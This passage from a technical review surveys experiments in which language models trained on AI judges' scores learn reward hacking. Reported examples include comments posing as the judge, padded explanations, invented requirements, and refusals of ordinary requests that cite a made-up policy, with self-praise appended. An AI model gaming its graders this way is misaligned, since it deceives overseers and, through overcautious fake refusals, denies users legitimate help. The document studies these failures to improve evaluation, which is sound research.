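A calibration with a real error can still pass a transport test if the sample is small. Setting a tolerance in advance and reporting an interval for the mean residual is more informative. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a residual standard deviation of 0.20, 50 labels give a margin of about 0.057, so they can't establish that the error is within the tolerance even if the observed mean residual is exactly zero. With 200 labels the margin is 0.028, and the calibration is acceptable if the observed mean residual is within 0.022 of zero.

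Such a result covers the average for one system, one judge, one reference and one mix of users. Errors can cancel within that average. Suppose the calibrated judge scores an agent's short replies 0.10 too low and its long replies 0.10 too high, and the agent writes equally many of each. The mean residual is then zero. If the next version writes only long replies, its average will be 0.10 too high, even though the judge has not changed. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals within ten score bands and within subgroups, which would reveal some of these cancelling errors but requires more labels.

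An audit also stops being valid when the judge is updated to a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tests a conversion from old scores to new ones, based on 40 items that both versions had scored. The conversion slightly improved predictions for a Qwen judge but worsened them for a Gemma judge. The software page for *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends repeating the transport test periodically with 40 to 60 fresh labels. With a standard deviation of 0.20, a test of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an error of about 0.08, so it can easily miss smaller shifts.

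The audit goes out of date fastest when developers train the system on the score itself. Calibration offers little protection. An isotonic curve keeps replies in the same order, apart from ties, so selecting by calibrated score favours the same flaws as selecting by raw score. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting absolute scores when more than 5 percent of the new scores fall outside the range people have labelled and the curve is flat there. That rule can catch an agent whose replies score above the labelled range, but it would miss the agent that learned to insult customers politely, because its replies get the same scores as ordinary harmless ones.

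## Training experiments with an exact check on the truth

Training a system on a judge's scores may improve its outputs or only raise their scores. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know the true quality of thousands of outputs at every stage of training, which is more than people can label. The experiments in this section therefore use mathematics, code or formal rules, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

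### The hidden-anchor audit

In a hidden-anchor audit, a program compares a system's answers with an answer key that is hidden from the judge and not used in training. Because the key cannot influence the judge's verdicts and the system cannot learn to satisfy it, the key remains an independent check however long training lasts.

In July 2026, a researcher ran such an audit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then judged whether each answer was correct, based on the question, the working and the final answer. Training used pairs of answers to the same question, one that the judge had passed and one that it had failed, and made the model more likely to write answers like the passed one. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen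 from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy against the hidden answer key had stayed at about 20 percent.

A control run used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the training pairs. The inflated pass rate did not appear, so the judge's reward had caused it, not the training method. But accuracy stayed flat in the control too, apparently because two short rounds were too little training to improve the model's arithmetic with any reward. The experiment therefore shows that a score can rise a long way without any improvement in accuracy, but it does not show that the judge's reward prevented an improvement that a perfect reward would have produced.

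The gap between score and truth follows from the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gives a judge's pass rate from its error rates. If the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, subtracting accuracy from the pass rate leaves

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is at most 1 and the last term can only reduce the gap, so

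gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

At an accuracy of 20 percent, the gap can be at most 80 points, and training brought it to 74. By then, the judge's discrimination had fallen to 0.06. Given the pass rate, this means the judge passed about 93 percent of wrong answers and 99 percent of correct ones.

The gaps were small where accuracy was high, as the bound requires. Accuracy was low in the main experiment because the researcher switched off the model's reasoning and asked for a short answer in a fixed format. When Qwen3 4B is allowed to reason, it solves 93 percent of these problems, so the gap could be at most 7 points. The result is therefore most relevant to systems working at the limit of their ability. A small maximum gap is also less reassuring for toxicity. If 90 percent of a chat agent's replies are harmless, a judge can overstate that share by at most 10 points, but an error that large would mean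 the judge missed every harmful reply.

Larger models under the same restriction did no better. The table shows results for models that judged their own answers, averaged over three runs on 128 test questions.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Judge's pass rate after (%) | Gap after (points) | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18 | 16 | 79 | 64 | 84 |
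| Qwen3 4B | 31 | 30 | 91 | 61 | 70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 33 | 95 | 62 | 67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42 | 39 | 92 | 53 | 61 |

The result also depends partly on chance. In five runs of the same procedure with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and not at all in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the five. A single run in which the pass rate doesn't rise without a gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

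### Why a panel of judges did not help

The wrong answers that Qwen3 4B learned to give also got past judges from other companies. After training, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all passed the same 581 wrong answers. In 255 of these cases, the three judges had not all passed the model's answer before training, and in 117 of the 255, none of them had. The model had never trained against the Llama and Gemma judges, so it had not simply learned the quirks of one judge.

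A panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges passed it still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65 percent across three runs. In the 55 percent run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57 percent, so adding the other two barely helped. The panel would have accepted 47 percent if the judges' errors had been independent, so shared errors explain only 8 of the 55 percentage points. The main problem is that each judge alone passed most wrong answers.

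Training with the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 percent.

### A judge that answers first

The researcher also told a judge to solve each problem independently and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. A second version of the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and the answer under review passed only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could see the answer under review the whole time.

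Under the second rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. A judge that solves 93 percent of the problems without being influenced by the answer it is shown gets 7 percent wrong, so on average it can accept at most about 7 percent of wrong answers. The actual figure should be lower, since two solvers often make different mistakes. The first judge's 71.9 percent is ten times this limit, so it cannot have been comparing the answer with an independent solution, whatever its instructions. It was presumably rating how plausible the answer looked.

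With only 128 questions, 1.2 percent corresponds to a single wrong answer. But other evidence supports the finding. A judge that solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the model's answers also accepted only about 1 percent of the wrong answers. When the researcher trained on this judge's verdicts, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy again stayed flat.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judges that grade tasks with a single right answer and have no answer key, rubric or other evidence. It assumes that such a judge solves the task itself, independently of the answer under review, and compares results. The 71.9 percent suggests that ordinary judging violates this assumption and that the answer-first rule makes it roughly true. If a judge is right with probability c and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other k − 1 possible answers, its false-positive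 rate is

(1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options, a judge that is right 93 percent of the time accepts 2.3 percent of wrong answers. A judge that is right 40 percent of the time accepts 20 percent of them and also rejects most correct answers, so the rule can make a weak judge worse. In a related test on program code, judges chose one of 16 programs as the best for each problem, and unit tests showed which programs worked. Answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, which could rarely solve the problems.

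Developers seem not to have adopted the rule. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examines 27 judge templates and examples that eight vendors supply with their evaluation software. In all 27, the judge receives the question and the answer together and gives an overall score. Nine include instructions to work through the problem step by step, but the judge has already been shown the answer. Thirteen supply a reference answer, which helps, but the weight it gets still depends on the judge.

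Three of the 27 concern subjective tasks, and the paper leaves them out because committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning there. The same is true of toxicity and style. A toxicity judge has nothing to solve before it reads the reply. It could write down its criteria first, but it would still have to decide whether the reply is contemptuous, and polite wording can mislead it at that step. Helpfulness is a mixed case. A judge could look up the refund deadline before reading what the agent told the customer, but it could not work out the right tone beforehand.

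### Larger models with reasoning switched on

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind without restricting the model's reasoning. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

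In this experiment, training on the judge at first raised the model's accuracy from slightly below the judge's own 67 percent to a peak of 72.6 percent. A model trained on the answer key peaked at 77.3 percent. After the judge-trained model peaked, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. An evaluator who compared reward and accuracy early in the run would have found both improving, and without an answer key nobody could have known when to stop.

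In its solutions, the model increasingly wrote comments that posed as the judge's remarks. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained such text. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the judge was instead shown two solutions and asked to pick the better one, the model learned to exploit it even faster.

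Adding a critic did help. In the debate version, the same model also learned to argue against each solution, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, which recovers 45 percent of the difference between training on the judge and training on the answer key. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. The critic was limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, it won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. Debate therefore gives the judge better information, but it also adds a second participant that can be rewarded for misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply where no objective truth exists.

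### Errors that slow training and errors that derail it

Some researchers report that training still works with quite inaccurate checks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this for random errors. As long as the discrimination J is above zero, training moves towards correct answers, and errors affect only its speed. When J is zero the model does not improve, and when J is below zero it gets worse. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are consistent with this. A model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5 percent each, and 0.869 with rates of 30 percent each. The lowest score across all combinations tested, 0.781, came from rates of 50 percent each, at which the verdict is random. Most of these figures come from a single run, and each is the highest of many measurements, so small differences mean little.

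Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones because a model cannot learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an exact arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. This happened even when the checker rejected every answer in English, an error rate of nearly 100 percent at the start of training.

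Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. In one condition, the checker passed any output that contained a particular word or phrase. When this was a harmless opening phrase, the models added it to otherwise sensible working, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When it was a word associated with program code, the models began to write imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The two errors are equally simple, but the second rewarded a habit that interfered with correct arithmetic.

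The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Another version of the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the tolerated range so that it covered only answers on one side of the correct value. The checker now made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them consistently towards either overestimates or underestimates. Using the exact check on one step in ten lifted most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

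### An exact score for every training output

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) recorded the proxy score and the true score of every output during training. The task concerns access rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. A model explains each decision by naming the features responsible. The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to check them all and work out exactly which features mattered. The true score combines the share of named features that are relevant (precision) with the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model named (recall).

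One of the flawed checks tests only whether the named features are sufficient to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter and the model names eight, including those three. The eight are sufficient, so the check gives a perfect score. But the true score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score is 0.55. Training on this check taught the model to pad its explanations. The proxy score ended at 0.940 on held-out rules, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

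Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each check's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Every run in the table started with a true score of 0.73.

| Check used in training | Selection error | True score at the end | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 | Improvement |
| Sufficiency only | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 | Padding |
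| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.50 | 0.71 | Almost no learning |
| 15% random errors per feature | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 | Dilution |
| Related features lumped together | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 | Little or no harm |
| Language model as reader | 0.09 | 0.87 | No harm |

(Two values are from two runs. The selection error for the language model comes from a separate audit on the training rules.)

The check that ignored reasons gave nearly every output full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Random errors did more harm than in the studies above, partly because a 15 percent error rate on each of ten features corrupts about 80 percent of outputs.

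The size of the gap between a judge's scores and the true scores was a poor predictor of harm to the trained model. One judge, a check based on an outdated version of the rules, scored outputs more than 0.3 below their true value by the end of training, yet the models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact score (0.88 and 0.84). The training method compares several outputs for the same question and rewards the better ones, so a constant error cancels out. The harm depends on whether the judge ranks outputs in the wrong order and whether the model can produce the outputs that the judge overrates.

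The researchers summarised their results as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with a usable signal

where damage is the loss in true score compared with exact training. They estimated β at 1.81 for checks that score too high and 0.77 for checks that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.21 × 0.55 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. The close match isn't independent confirmation, since this run was among those used to fit β. In ten runs with other software and models, the sufficiency check always did some damage, but only between 0.02 and 0.10, and none of the explanations that the researchers tested accounts for the difference. They therefore stand by the direction of the effect and not by the numbers.

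The result for the language model judge is encouraging, but it came from one run, and the judge, a version of Claude Haiku, only had to list the features that each explanation named. A program did the rest of the scoring. Listing features is far easier than deciding whether a reply is toxic. The run also shows that the sign of a gap depends on the sample. The judge scored too low on the audit texts but too high on the outputs of the model being trained at the start of training (0.88 compared with a true 0.73).

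### Predicting which error a model will exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses that a given model never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one training will exploit first. For each type of wrong answer they calculate its exposure:

exposure = how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

The number of times per step that training rewards an error is the number of outputs per step, times the share of outputs with that error, times the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. Error type A makes up 3 percent of them and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, while type B makes up 1 percent and the judge accepts 90 percent. Training then rewards A about 4.6 times per step and B about 2.3 times, so A should take over first even though the judge accepts B at a higher rate.

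They tested this with 14 known types of degenerate answer, such as empty formatting or a bare assertion that the answer is right. The seven judges compared each answer with a reference solution. In 12 of the 36 training runs, the model learned to exploit an error. The first type of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, had the highest false-positive rate in 6, and was the most frequent in only 2.

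A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9 percent of ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited another judge, which was right on 93.3 percent, in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted two types of degenerate answer far more often than the other did, but such answers were too rare in the accuracy test to lower its score much.

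Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method gives each output credit according to how far its reward lies above the average for its group, measured in standard deviations. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted output gets

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

On hard problems q was about 0.2, which gives a credit of 1.9. On easy problems q was about 0.64, which gives a credit of 0.7. An accepted error therefore gains little when most answers pass. A type of error becomes rarer if the judge accepts it less often than the average output. Under this kind of training, veiled insults would become rarer if a toxicity judge passed 90 percent of them but 95 percent of all replies.

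Lyu and colleagues also blocked one error type by rule in each of four repeated runs. They correctly predicted the first type exploited in three of the runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none. When they blocked the type that had previously been exploited first, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure predicts only the first error exploited. In several runs, a type that the judge accepted even more often later replaced that first one.

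The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted these errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model originally produced them in 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for training to pick up, so the researchers added examples to its earlier training data. Runs without planted examples showed no exploitation. Newer judges may also be harder to fool in these ways. Qwen3.8 27B accepted the most successful type of error on only 1.5 percent of problems, so the researchers did not train against it. Nobody has yet tested the method on errors that people didn't already know about.

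### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out mathematically when reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the judge accepts every correct output, so that its only errors are wrong outputs it accepts. If p is the share of outputs that the judge accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then

correctness = p × (1 − q)

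Suppose p rises from 60 to 70 percent while q rises from 30 to 45 percent. Correctness falls from 42 to 38.5 percent, although the score has gone up by 10 points. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the loss from a worse mix of accepted outputs, and the right side is the gain from accepting more outputs.

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, errors that are already common receive a larger share of the reward, which makes them more common still. Second, depending on how the model generalises, a change that makes correct outputs more likely may also make accepted errors more likely. If it increases the likelihood of accepted errors more than that of correct outputs, q rises. If it increases it less, it counteracts the first effect. In a small simulated example, correctness improved when 10 percent of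 accepted outputs were wrong at the start, improved and then declined at 30 percent, and declined throughout at 50 percent.

A monitor with access only to the prompts, outputs and verdicts cannot detect such errors. Moya and colleagues compare two worlds with the same judge. In one, every accepted output is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the judge's verdicts, so it leaves identical records in both worlds, and any alarm based on those records goes off equally often in both. An evaluator who has only unlabelled outputs faces the same problem when checking whether a calibration still holds for a new system. The proof need not apply to a monitor that also uses information about the task itself, such as what a correct answer must look like.

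The researchers therefore add audits, which show whether some of the accepted outputs are correct. Their correction moves the model away from the errors that the audits find. It leaves out any part of that movement that would change how fast total acceptance grows, so any reduction in accepted errors has to come with an equal gain in correct outputs. The mathematical guarantee requires audits to cover all the errors and applies to idealised training in very small steps.

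One experiment tested the correction on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and the prompts contained a misleading hint that was right only in those two. After the model was trained on this judge alone, the judge accepted 99.4 percent of its outputs, but only 2.2 percent of all outputs were fully correct. This gap of 97.2 points is close to the maximum of 97.8 that the hidden-anchor bound allows. With audits of every accepted output, 97.2 percent of outputs were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2 percent were.

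With an exact check, auditing a quarter of all accepted outputs takes little work. Auditing that many for toxicity with human labels would take much more, and the labels would contain errors. Audits used this way also become part of the training signal, so the model can learn to exploit the labellers' mistakes. To find out whether the correction worked, an evaluator needs a separate set of labels that is not used in training.

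## Training experiments with a stronger judge as the reference

No program can check whether a letter of complaint is persuasive or whether medical advice leaves out something important. To study training on open-ended tasks like these, researchers usually use a stronger model's scores as the reference. A weaker judge supplies the reward, and the stronger one scores the same outputs without influencing the training. Researchers often call the stronger model the gold judge, although its scores are also only a model's judgments.

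### The overoptimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI established this kind of experiment in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judges were reward models, which are language models that output a single score for a response. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better response from many pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

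They plotted both scores against the distance between the optimised model and the original one. The distance comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of

log(probability under the optimised model / probability under the original model)

It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the optimised model favours outputs that the original would rarely produce. The distance d is the square root of this divergence. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins, which gives a divergence of

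KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms and the original model's average score set to zero, the gold scores followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α determines the gain from optimisation, and β determines how quickly errors reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is then 1 − 0.4d, which is zero at d = 2.5. The gold score peaks there at 1.25, with a divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400. The table also includes an invented proxy score of 1.3 × d, because real proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d.

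| Responses to choose from (n) | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.47 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.11 | 1.16 | 2.95 |

The gap grows from the start, long before the gold score falls. A growing gap therefore shows only that the proxy increasingly overstates the benefit of further optimisation, not that further optimisation does harm. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in initial slope (0.3 × d here) mainly to regressional Goodhart, and the part that grows faster (0.2 × d²) mostly to extremal Goodhart.

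For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, d is about 4.5 and the divergence is about 20. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two divergences are not comparable measures of effort.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. Using larger proxies and training them on more data each raised the gold score. Penalising the model for moving away from the original had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

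Later work extended the curves to newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and tested how much adding comparison data helps. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

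No human rated any outputs for these curves, so the curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how accurate the gold model is. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They also warn that their results may not apply in real settings because reward models may make correlated errors.

### High gold scores for useless answers

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference, or "gold", judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned in writing before scoring. The researchers then used the smaller judges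 to train three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

With judges that did not reason, the result resembled the 2022 curves. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but none of the judges prevented the fall.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. By this score alone, reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem, and the researchers then read the outputs.

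In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained Llama model refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, and a note that the refusal was correct and well explained. Finally, it made up a policy prohibiting exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. If these were a random sample, at least 97 percent of the model's outputs probably used it. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and several attempts at more specific warnings failed.

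The trick also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the trained Llama model scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent, but only 39.1 percent on difficult prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on difficult prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than two randomly chosen judges. The models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on the benchmark.

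A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training was no guide to the outcome. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's | 85.1 | Low |
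| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's | 85.9 | High, from deceptive outputs |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet only the second led to high gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. A less favourable possibility is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning inherits its weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit the small judge also learns to exploit the large one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but inherited weaknesses would explain the useless answers.

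### Three frontier models as the reference

A panel of judges from different companies should be harder to fool than a single gold judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their reference. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A training verifier, a judge that decides whether each criterion is met, supplied the reward. The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

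Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria since the last check that all three panel models rejected. For example, if the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject the same 39, the share is 39 percent.

| Training verifier | Field | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
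| Weak | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while the verifier's own score kept rising. Wrongly credited criteria increased similarly when the trained models were larger, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

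In about a third of the 53,447 errors, the verifier gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, for instance when it named three symptoms but did not explain them as required. In another third, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied. In most of the rest, the answer was on roughly the right topic but lacked the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

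Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the models against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria that experts marked as met and for those they marked as not met.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
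| Unanimous panel verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this test, the panel was no better than the strong verifier, even though each panel model matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. The experts can also be wrong, and the researchers note that scores of about 80 are in the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. When the panel rejects a fifth of what the strong verifier newly credits, the panel may therefore be wrong in some of those cases. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, so the test also doesn't show how accurate the panel was on answers from the trained models.

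The rising rejection rate under the weak verifier is much better evidence. Training rewarded answers that satisfied the weak verifier, and failing the panel earned no reward, so the panel's own errors are unlikely to have caused the growing gap. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, were consistent with this. Physicians wrote its criteria, although GPT-4.1 did the grading. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it ended at 0.316.

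The researchers also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks while the model is learning to follow the rubric. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked. Measuring it takes little compute, but the evidence that it works comes from the panel, so it may miss the same problems the panel misses.

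### A strong verifier with an incomplete rubric

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

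The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer could be wrong.

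This comparison is useful because the same three models gave opposite verdicts when the question changed. A stronger judge with the same rubric would not have revealed the problem. But no people compared the two sets of answers, and the size of the decline may depend on the judges' preferences. The largest loss was in conciseness, and in the study by Maia Polo and colleagues, judges gave less credit for length than people did. The losses in factual correctness are more worrying. On HealthBench questions, where the criteria are less one-sided, the overall decline was only 0.24 points.

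### What a small gap is worth

A stronger judge can reveal only errors that it does not share. If G is the amount by which the training judge overstates quality, and the reference repeats a share s of that error but is otherwise correct, then

measured gap = (1 − s) × G

A measured gap of 3 points means that the training judge is 3 points too high if s is 0, 6 points too high if s is 0.5, and 30 points too high if s is 0.9. The evaluator cannot calculate s from the two judges' scores alone.

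There is plenty of evidence that s can be large. The training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all gave the deceptive refusals high scores. In the arithmetic experiment with a hidden answer key, training made wrong answers more likely to be accepted, even by judges from other companies. Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better instructions may not help much. Jev's developer warns that Jev may read scope and negation too literally. Rao and Callison-Burch explicitly told LLM judges to heed both, but the judges still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

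Requiring a unanimous panel doesn't avoid this problem. Counting an error only when all three models reject the answer prevents false alarms from a single judge, but it also misses any wrong answer that both the training verifier and at least one panel member accept. The strong verifier and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI, so the panel may have missed more errors in the strong verifier's runs than in runs that used a verifier from an unrelated company.

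A reference can still be useful without being fully independent. If it shares half of the training judge's errors, it exposes the other half, so a score inflated by 30 points shows up as a gap of 15. The 2022 curves, the runs with non-reasoning judges and the weak medical verifier all produced obvious gaps, revealing problems that the training score alone did not show.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reference can work without being a stronger judge. The researchers gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and used the score without the bonus as the reference. Qwen3.5 27B was the judge for both scores. In six of eight training runs, the trained model learned to collect the bonus, and the gap between the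 two scores revealed this. The reference worked because it lacked the bias that the researchers had added. In practice, an evaluator doesn't know in advance which of a judge's errors the reference needs to avoid.

Real judges also differ in how easily they are fooled. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes tests in which researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 80.6 percent of the time, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. If a model trained against the Llama judge learned to write only such phrases, scoring its answers with o1 would almost certainly reveal this.

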